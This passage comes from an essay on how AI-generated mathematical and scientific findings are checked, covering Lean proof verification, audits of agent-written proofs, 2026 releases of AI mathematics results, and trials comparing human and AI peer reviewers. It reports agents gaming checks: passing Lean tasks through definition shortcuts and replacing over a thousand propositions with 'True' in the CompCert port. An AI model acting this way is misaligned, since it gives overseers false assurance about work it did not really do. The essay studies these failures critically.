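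DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three authors, have since restated their case in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), which attacks OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. One of their examples is Euler's formula, according to which a solid's number of corners, minus its edges, plus its faces, is always 2. A proof of it was accepted, but the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cavity inside. Mathematicians took another hundred years to work out which solids the formula covers. The example shows, as DeMillo and Lipton argue, that definitions need human debate, but it also shows how long a flaw can survive among attentive readers.

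The argument about definitions is harder to answer. Kallel and El Louadi develop a version of it from a 1988 paper by the philosopher James Fetzer. To check mechanically that a formal statement means the same as an informal question, one needs a formal version of the question. But then someone must check that this version means the same as the original, and so on. The regress stops only when somebody judges that the formal text means what people meant, and Kallel and El Louadi conclude that this has to be a human. But the regress shows only that a proof checker can't do it. A language model that compares the two texts is also making a judgement, and experts could audit a sample of its comparisons. These experts would have to come from the field that uses the question, because its meaning there depends on how people in the field use it.

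In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that mathematics would need human readers even if machines never made mistakes. He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. Mathematicians could once aim at the first stage and expect the rest to follow, because people who solved a hard problem usually developed techniques and trained students along the way. If machines find and verify proofs in large numbers, the later stages become the bottleneck. Tao thinks that automatic filters could save referees time but that acceptance cannot be automated, because it consists of other mathematicians absorbing a result into their own work. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not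 publish it. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

Gusev and Bernal Neira agree that reading a checked proof is valuable, but they call it learning rather than review. The right description depends on what the reader wants to do with the proof. An engineer who uses a bound in a program needs it to hold, while a mathematician who wants to extend the method needs to know why it works. Tao's rule would also keep some correct and useful results out of journals until someone could explain them. Gusev and Bernal Neira would release them immediately, labeling each claim with the checks it has passed and whether a person has read it.

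The risk of shared blind spots is a reason to want people who understand the science. If a few widely used models have the same blind spot, it could spread through a whole literature, and only someone who understands the field independently of those models would be able to notice it.

### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI tools can exploit the limits of human cognition and leave scientists thinking they understand more about the world than they do. They distinguish three illusions of understanding.

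The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. For example, people think they can explain how a zipper works until they try. A grower who has read an agent's fluent account of how a lamp speeds up growth may feel the same confidence until someone asks which part of the light is responsible. Tao notes that people writing proofs tend to leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. Polished machine-written proofs may lack these traces, making them easy to read but hard to learn from, which could worsen the illusion.

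Someone under the illusion of exploratory breadth believes they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those the tool can test. An agent might try every explanation that the columns of the seedling spreadsheet allow, and its users might conclude that they had ruled out the alternatives, even though nobody had recorded the temperature near the heater. Across a field, the same illusion could hide the fact that people are studying a narrower range of topics.

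The illusion of objectivity is the belief that a tool has no standpoint, or that it represents all standpoints. An automated reviewer trained on a journal's past decisions would favour the kinds of work the journal's editors had favoured, but authors might take its scores as neutral.

Messeri and Crockett argue in a perspective piece that these illusions are a risk, but they do not measure how common the illusions are among scientists. A scientist can also rely on a finding without any illusion of understanding it, as when a physicist uses a theorem because a proof checker accepted it and knows that she can't follow the proof. The risk seems greater when a finding comes with a convincing explanation.

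A simple way to test whether people understand a finding is to ask them to explain it themselves. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, notes that people can expose their illusion of understanding by trying to explain how something works, perhaps because trying makes them notice gaps in their knowledge. This supports Tao's rule about talks, outside mathematics as well as within it, as long as the authors prepare the talk themselves and take questions.

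### When a machine has already checked

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output when one should question it, could make a human reviewer less careful after an automated check. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice because a machine now does the work, could also leave a field with too few people able to audit its machines.

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment with 758 consultants that bears on automation bias. Consultants who used GPT-4, a model from 2023, did much better than those without it on tasks the model could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it could not. Automation bias would produce the worse result, since consultants who ignored the model's bad advice should have done about as well as those who had no model. But the consultants were using the model to produce answers, while a referee reads someone else's work,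 usually knows the subject well and expects to find faults, so the effect on referees could be smaller. It could also be larger, because a referee who skips a step may never find out that it mattered.

The closest evidence they cite for deskilling comes from education. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better on exercises but worse once they lost access. A tutor that gave hints instead of answers removed the harm, though the students who used it did no better afterwards than students who had never had a model. The students with unrestricted access failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had. The experiment is therefore more relevant to how fields will train new reviewers than to whether experienced referees get worse. New reviewers used to learn by doing the smaller tasks that agents now do.

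Better models could make automation bias more or less harmful. They give bad advice less often, but people may then stop looking for it.

The harm from trusting an automated reviewer too much also depends on how good the human check was. If the automated reviewer passes 20% of false findings and a person independently catches 30% of those, close to the detection rate for planted errors, together they pass 14%. If the person trusts the machine and stops checking, the figure rises to 20%. With an expert who catches 80%, the pair would pass only 4%, so if the expert stopped checking, five times as many false findings would get through. Careful specialists therefore have the most reason to form their own view before they see the machine's result.

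### Who answers for a wrong acceptance

If a journal publishes the lamp paper after an automated review, and growers buy lamps that don't raise their yields, it may be unclear who is responsible for the mistake. The author could blame the agent that did the analysis, the editor could blame the automated reviewer, and the reviewer's developer could say the journal used the tool for something it wasn't built to do.

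According to the accountability argument, a person or an institution must decide whether to accept a finding, because someone has to answer for that decision and a model can't when it has nothing to lose. The Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, takes a similar view of authorship, saying in the passage Tao quotes that credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to present a single result at an ordinary meeting of the American Mathematical Society, where a representative would have to defend it and the company would risk its reputation.

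Gusev and Bernal Neira agree that a person or an institution must be responsible for acting on a review, as editors are now, but they object to the idea that someone should therefore sign off every finding. A responsible person who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". When a result took months to produce, people couldn't sign much more than they understood. Now they can sign more, and outsiders can't tell from a signature whether the signer has read the work. If careers depended on how much people reviewed, the easy course would be to approve more than anyone could read.

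This is a good objection to signatures on every finding, but a journal could still be accountable in another way. The director of a clinical laboratory is responsible for whether the machines are calibrated, even though she does not repeat every blood test. A journal could similarly be responsible for the checks it chose, the error rate it tolerated and how quickly it withdrew findings that proved wrong. Publishing an error rate would not be enough, because that obliges nobody to correct the record. The comparison with blood tests is limited, because a laboratory can calibrate its machines on samples with known contents, while a journal has few new findings whose truth it already knows.

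### Truth, understanding and responsibility

Much of this debate conflates three questions whose answers can differ: whether a result is true, whether anyone understands it, and who is responsible for it. Experts worked with the quantum Stein's lemma for years, and its authors had published it under their names, but its proof had a gap. A verified proof can be correct even if nobody can explain it, and an editor can take responsibility for a paper she has neither understood nor checked.

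*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) separates the first two questions for mathematics. In its account, a proof certificate settles whether a statement is true, and acceptance by the community decides whether it is "yet mathematics". This slightly overstates what the certificate settles, since it covers only the formal statement, but the division is useful. A field could accept a result as true because an agent with a good record approved it, and still decline to build on it until someone understands it. Gusev and Bernal Neira would allow that if the field called it a policy and gave its reason, so that nobody mistook it for a claim about what machines can't do. But anyone who wants human referees because they catch more errors is making a claim that an audit could test.

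## Formal proof checking and the mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is the field best equipped to check machine-generated findings, because a proof assistant can examine every line of a proof. In 2026, AI companies announced many mathematical results with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, and hundreds more without Lean proofs. How strongly a Lean proof supports an announced result depends on what Lean checked in that case.

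### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs, all written as code. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user first defines "even", for example as equal to some whole number added to itself. She then states that for any even numbers a and b, a + b is even. Her proof takes whole numbers r and s with a = r + r and b = s + s, and shows that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s). Lean expands this into very small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Lean's developers keep the kernel small so that people can audit it. The tools that search for proofs, including language models, don't need to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

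New Lean proofs can use definitions and theorems from Mathlib, a large shared library of checked mathematics. Every proof depends on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, names the three that Mathlib relies on. One is the axiom of choice, and the other two concern when statements or grouped objects count as equal. Lean can list all the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader who finds a fourth knows that the author assumed something extra. The list also shows any use of "sorry", a placeholder for a step the author has not proved. In some proofs, Lean's compiler does part of the checking, so readers have to trust much more code than the kernel.

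If Lean's kernel accepts a proof and the list contains only the three standard axioms, the formal statement follows from those axioms, given the definitions it uses, unless the checking software is faulty. But the formal statement may not express what the author meant. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), which describes a system for running proof-writing agents, adds limits that matter when an agent has access to files and the internet. A pass does not show that the agent kept the statement it was given, that it worked without looking up a reference solution, or that the reviewed file is the one it submitted.

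### True theorems that say nothing

Suppose a paper claims that a formula gives a prime number for every n between 10 and 20, and whoever writes the formal statement swaps the two bounds. The statement now covers every n greater than 20 and less than 10. No such number exists, so there can be no counterexample, and Lean will accept a very short proof. It would also accept a proof that the formula never gives a prime for those n. The axiom list would show nothing unusual in either case.

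Mathematicians call such a statement vacuously true. Swapped bounds are easy to spot in one line, but a research theorem may have a dozen conditions that depend on definitions in several files, and two of them may conflict without anyone noticing. One safeguard is to ask for an example that meets all the conditions, since no such example exists for the theorem with swapped bounds.

A definition can also make a theorem trivial. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a formalisation in kinetic theory, the study of large numbers of moving particles, that included a statement about a class of test functions. Lean accepted it, but a human reviewer noticed that the class contained only the function that is zero everywhere, so the statement was trivial.

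### What audits of Lean proofs have found

Several audits in 2026 looked for faults of this kind, and Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise three of them. Vamshi and Yang audited 44 compiled proofs, all from one model on one benchmark, and rejected 19 because they used a placeholder that assumes the result. The placeholder appears in the axiom list, so these failures are easy to catch if someone checks the list. Paglieri and colleagues studied a swarm of research agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. The axiom list does not reveal this, because the shortcut changes the meaning of the statement rather than its proof. Each figure comes from a single system, so neither shows how common such faults are elsewhere.

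The statements that agents are asked to prove can also be faulty. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman found hundreds of defects in the benchmarks that developers use to measure how well models prove theorems in Lean. Some statements were true only because nothing could meet their conditions, while others lacked an assumption or covered the wrong kind of number. A model can therefore score points for proving something other than the intended statement. For a 2025 benchmark, models translated ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. An automated filter that compared meanings rejected most of the translations Lean had accepted, and experts then removed more. Newer models may translate better, but Lean still can't check whether a translation matches the original problem.

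The largest failure of this kind was in software. CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run, and it has a machine-checked proof that its translation is correct. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved it from Rocq, another proof assistant, to Lean in six weeks. The first audit of the whole project found that 1,091 propositions had been replaced by the single word "True", which needs no real proof. It also found that the command that seemed to build the whole project compiled only one top-level file, which imported none of the translated modules. The team repaired both faults and listed 4,908 items that needed proofs, of which 170 were already complete. In the last review round, 25 units still lacked an accepted result. After a limited repair and recheck, the project's expert waived the remaining planned reviews. The paper calls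 this an engineering judgement that does not establish that the two versions are equivalent.

Most of these faults are in statements and definitions, which are usually much shorter than proofs, so people can concentrate on them. In *Prove2Me* (2026), a platform for group formalisation projects, people audit a core of formal statements before any proving starts. Agents then supply the proofs and can add any intermediate lemmas. Nobody needs to read those lemmas, because the kernel accepts only valid proofs of the audited statements. To help with the audit, an agent that has not seen the original source translates each Lean statement into ordinary mathematics. A person compares the translation with the source and has to confirm each statement separately.

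Translating the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics helps because someone who knows what the code should mean can easily miss an error in it. But the agent that translates the statement may misread a definition in the same way as the agent that wrote it, and the translation would then match the intended theorem even though the formal statement is wrong.

The risk that a formal statement misrepresents the problem seems greatest when one model produces the result, the manuscript and the formalisation. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. This weakens the check on the statements, since a model that has misunderstood a problem may make the same mistake in the manuscript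 and in Lean. Lean's kernel still checks the proofs just as strictly, whoever wrote them.

### How far the main results were checked

Three releases between August and October 2026 attracted the most attention, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| Release | Formal proof | Human reading | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, zeros of the zeta function, August | Yes | Mathematicians read and condensed the argument | A second proof by a different method gives the same bounds |
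| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes equations, September | Yes, but parts differ from the written proof | Incomplete; the paper is 166 pages long | Outside mathematicians found mismatches between the two proofs |
| OpenAI, 722 manuscripts, October | About 42% of the main results | Scattered, by specialists | Three withdrawn and 14 revised soon after release |

The best-checked of the three results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and says that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. There are infinitely many of these zeros, so partial results give the share that must lie on the line among zeros up to a given height, as that height grows. The best previous result, from 2020, was about 42%. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the hypothesis and left all the mathematics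 to it. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven share to more than 66%. It generated over 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents.

Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, reviewers looked for specific gaps, and a Lean formalisation followed. Later, an independent proof by a different method gave the same bounds. These checks cover each other's weaknesses. Lean would catch a faulty step that every reader had missed. Human readers could notice if the formal statement defined the share of zeros wrongly. The second proof supports the theorem even if the Lean statement is flawed, provided it does not rely on a faulty step from the first.

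### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of one million dollars. The official problem description offers four statements to prove: that solutions stay smooth (A and B), or that they can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid (C and D).

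On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. An internal model running as about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean. By comparison, people took more than a decade to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, finishing in 2014.

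The agents' solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The outside force makes the problem easier in one respect, because the equations give the force needed to produce any flow. Anyone could therefore make a fluid break down by applying an infinite force. It is much harder to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth, because several terms in the equations have to grow without limit and cancel almost exactly.

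The formal statement matters because Lean would have accepted the proof even if the definition of a smooth force had accidentally allowed a force that becomes infinite at the moment of breakdown, which would have made the theorem nearly worthless. CodeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a copy of the project's description, gives the formal theorems in words. The theorem for fluids in unlimited space is that some smooth starting flow and force exist for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for ever. A matching theorem covers fluids in a repeating box. Both are easier to check than a new theorem with its own definitions, because they correspond closely to statements that mathematicians published in 2000.

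On 11 September the Clay Institute said the Navier–Stokes problem "has apparently been settled", but its process for evaluating a solution and assigning credit is slow. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. The version without an outside force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem, is still open.

Many people have treated the Lean check as close to conclusive. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that it gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean all but guarantees that a proof is correct. Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think anyone had completely verified it, at least among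 humans. The first two follow-up papers by other researchers used the construction without checking it. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument at the end of October, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. They had good reason to think the theorem was true but had learned little from its proof so far.

### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

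In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed that Lean had not checked at least parts of the written argument in the Navier–Stokes paper, although readers might assume it had. When an agent formalises a proof, it usually receives a formal statement and a written proof, then revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. This procedure does not require the Lean proof to follow the written one. If the written proof contains an error, the agent has to depart from it to succeed.

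The simplest example from Bastounis and colleagues is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. When they asked for the argument as a Lean proof, the model returned a correct proof with the right factors. A reader who saw the two proofs side by side could easily conclude that Lean had verified the false one.

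The Navier–Stokes paper compares two of its estimates with their closest counterparts in the Lean code. The first estimate gives the number of derivatives of a function that must be controlled in order to control the first m derivatives of another function calculated from it. This number is m + 4 in the paper and m + 5 in the Lean code. Both proofs add up an infinite series, but the terms of the Lean series shrink faster, which makes the sum easier to bound but requires one more derivative. The second estimate limits an effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The two proofs use different arguments, and neither bound clearly implies the other.

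Both estimates in the paper may still be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether they are. The mismatch doesn't affect the theorem, because the Lean proof reaches it without the paper's sharper estimates. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to build on the work, because they often reuse an estimate from the middle of a proof. Someone who took the m + 4 bound from this paper would be relying on a step that Lean hasn't checked. Bastounis and colleagues therefore say that such papers need the same peer review as any other.

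They also argue that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Whether an expression has a definite meaning can depend on a question that no program can always answer, such as whether some other program will ever stop running. They show that resolving such ambiguities is, in general, even harder than determining whether a program will stop. But ordinary papers seldom depend on such extreme cases, and human translators have no general method for them either. A translator that is right 99% of the time would still be very useful. GPT-6 Astra described both mismatches when the researchers pointed it to the passages and asked about them, which is some evidence that models can help.

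### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. They include claimed solutions to well-known problems, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

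The first errors emerged within a day of release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two took from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an updated citation.

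The sign error was found after publication, but accounts differ on who found it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's later article, drawing on Scientific American, says that experts detected the error and does not mention an audit. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* credits "researchers" in one passage and OpenAI in another. Knowing who found the error would help indicate whether OpenAI was still checking its own work or relying on readers to do so.

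Lean catches mistakes such as sign errors, if the Lean proof follows the written argument. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he also expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones, and is most worried about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

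An audit could estimate the error rate among manuscripts without a formal proof. If the 42% applies to manuscripts, there are about 420 of these. If experts checked 60 of them at random and found no errors, they could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 5%. The reading reported so far does not support such an estimate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts, but he chose them because they were in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

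The number of problems the model failed to solve also matters. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too. A result with a sound Lean proof is true regardless of the failures, but they could matter a lot for the other results. If the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote false proofs for the rest, a filter that passed every correct proof and only 2% of the false ones would still let through 74 false proofs, about a fifth of the published results. The real numbers may be much better, but outsiders can't work them out without knowing how the model failed and how the company chose what to publish.

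The manuscripts also vary in how easy they are to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

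OpenAI announced more results on 26 October. It said that its model had proved the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. OpenAI said the model had also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It released the model's output for both results so that experts could start to examine them.

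### Correct but already known

Lean also does not check whether a theorem is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. The claim was wrong, as Çıtak (2026) recalls in *OpenAI reasoning model disproves 80-year-old Erdős geometry conjecture*, because GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. If someone had formalised those solutions, Lean could have accepted all ten, because the mistake was in calling them new. Finding forgotten solutions is useful, and it would have caused no trouble if OpenAI had announced it as that. Çıtak also reports that in May 2026 OpenAI said a newer model had disproved a geometry conjecture that Erdős posed in 1946, this time with an original proof.

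The attempt on 700 of Erdős's problems, which used Google's Gemini, shows how many candidates disappear at each stage of checking.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Candidate solutions | 212 | 30% |
| Candidates graded | 200 | 94% |
| Correct | 63 | 32% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 21% |

Gusev and Bernal Neira note that even the results left at the end of this process were mostly rediscoveries. A proof checker could have helped with the step from 200 to 63, where graders rejected incorrect solutions. The next step removed 50 correct solutions that were not meaningful, for example because they answered a reading of the problem that Erdős can't have intended. Recognizing such solutions requires someone who knows the purpose of the problem, and finding out whether the remaining 13 were new requires a literature search.

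These figures come from one system early in 2026, and newer models probably produce a larger share of correct solutions. That would not necessarily improve the later stages. If 190 of the 200 solutions had been correct, and the same share of correct solutions had been meaningful, about 39 would have remained. The graders would also have had to filter out 151 correct but unimportant solutions instead of 50.

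### Objections from mathematicians

Much of the criticism of these releases is about how AI companies behave rather than whether the theorems are true. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration called *A severe misalignment of AI in mathematics*. They argued that AI companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks harms the field and the people who work in it, and called on mathematicians, companies and society to respond urgently. More than 8,000 people signed a joint statement complaining that OpenAI had rushed out the Navier–Stokes result without writing it up properly or citing earlier work.

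Gusev and Bernal Neira share the worry about rushed announcements but don't think that using AI on famous problems is itself harmful. They argue that anyone with access to the models can now do this, so it will happen whether or not the companies stop. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the declaration was about what companies do. A single researcher could publish a rushed proof, but few could run 10,000 agents at once or attract as much attention.

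Proof checkers also cannot settle disputes over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had worked for about a year on a related approach, using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. The day before OpenAI's announcement, they published proofs that two simpler systems of fluid equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted the run, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company recognises their priority on one of the two systems. It also says that anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. Settling the matter would require records of the model's training and the agents' work, which a Lean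 file does not contain.

Some mathematicians had already raised a similar objection to the ten results from August. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that they were unhappy with the results' academic rigour, even though each result came with a Lean proof.

After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of more than 700 files at once a show of power, not scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Others welcomed the release, including Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, who said it marked the start of a new era and went beyond even the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI has answered the critics mainly with promises. It says it welcomes review, will withdraw manuscripts it can't repair and will keep adding formal proofs and corrections. It also plans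 to fund workshops and conferences on the results and to improve its explanations and citations. An outside advisory group has drawn up guidelines for releases.

Some mathematicians also suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself. A few were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that these mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. The company published summaries of some of the model's reasoning but not the prompts, so readers can't check who chose the problems.

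OpenAI has handled its most recent major claim more cautiously, and mathematicians have criticised that too. On 26 October it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, which is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. The company has not released the 1,147-page proof, but has given it to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they publish it. Many critics had asked for checking first in the case of the 722 manuscripts. But OpenAI would have drawn less criticism if it had waited for the check to finish before announcing the result, because nobody outside the committee can test the claim while the proof is withheld.

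## Experiments on human and machine reviewers

Most scientific findings cannot be written as proofs for a program to check, so a person or a model has to judge them. Researchers have tested such reviewers in two main ways. Some plant errors in a manuscript and count how many the reviewers report, which measures detection because the experimenters know what is wrong. Others compare the scores and verdicts that papers receive. A high score shows that a paper persuaded its reviewer, which confident writing and a long appendix can help with, as well as being right.

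### Planted errors and human reviewers

The main trials with human reviewers are old and come from medicine. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers ...*, gave reviewers at a general medical journal a manuscript with inserted weaknesses. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) used a fictitious manuscript in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested the effect of training in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*

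| Trial | Reviewers | Planted in the manuscript | Found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | 221 | 8 weaknesses | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 203 | 10 major errors | About a third |
| Schroter and colleagues, 2008, first review | 522 | 9 major errors | 2.6 (29%) |

In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, 16% of the reviewers found none of the weaknesses. In the trial by Baxt and colleagues, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more recent case from a large machine learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviewers identified an inserted flaw.

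These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, since a reviewer who finds one fatal error can recommend rejection without listing the other eight. But missing the gap between results and conclusions is harder to excuse, because most readers rely on referees to catch it. Journals also use several reviewers. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, all three will miss it 34% of the time. For a subtle flaw that each notices 10% of the time, that figure rises to 73%.

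Training has helped reviewers only modestly, as in the short courses that Schroter and colleagues tried. In *Effects of Experimental Interventions to Improve the Biomedical Peer-Review Process*, Gaudino, Robinson and colleagues (2021) combined results from randomised trials and found that measures aimed at reviewers raised the quality of reviews by 0.20 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, the average reviewer who received such help would write a better review than about 58% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the help had no effect.

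Reviewers also disagree a lot. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) pooled 48 studies and found that Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, averaged 0.17. Kappa is 0 when two reviewers agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If both reviewers accept half of the papers they see, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree just under 59% of the time. The intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement with a similar scale, averaged 0.34.

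Whole committees are not much more consistent than individual reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2014 and again in 2021, two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. Both times, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. An AI reviewer that perfectly matched human verdicts would therefore be matching decisions that are partly random. But reviewers can disagree without being careless, because each may have found a different real problem.

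### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Kim, Yoon and colleagues therefore judged individual criticisms instead of verdicts. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, for which the original human reviews were public. Agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the manuscripts as they stood before peer review, with access to the supplementary files and any code. The researchers split all the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating them. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and then whether it came with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

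| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct points were more often important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically significant. The format may explain part of the difference, since the agents could raise at most five points per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine, and human reviewers often include typos and other small matters to help the author. The cap itself may not explain much, because a later version of the system that used GPT-5.4 and allowed fifteen points kept about the same share of good points, according to an automated judge.

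The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods, and also for reading the submitted code, which exposed bugs and leaks of test data into training. In one paper on simulating electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 noticed that the main text and the algorithm described the central formula differently, so readers could not tell which version the researchers had run. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist who rated the point admitted to not regularly looking at code because it takes too long.

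About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct. But the three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, and 59% of those that the scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported. A journal that replaced its human reviewers with these agents would therefore have lost about two fifths of the best human criticisms.

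The AI reviewers often made mistakes because they didn't know what a field considers normal. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not releasing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its fits. A specialist replied that CERN keeps such information internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because outsiders still can't reproduce the fits, and someone from another field might agree with the agent. Other mistakes were misreadings. Claude Opus 4.5 accused an air pollution paper of ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper described its correction for that bias in a numbered equation. The researchers attribute these misreadings to the agents' limited memory. An agent that runs out of room while reading a long document summarises what it has read and loses details.

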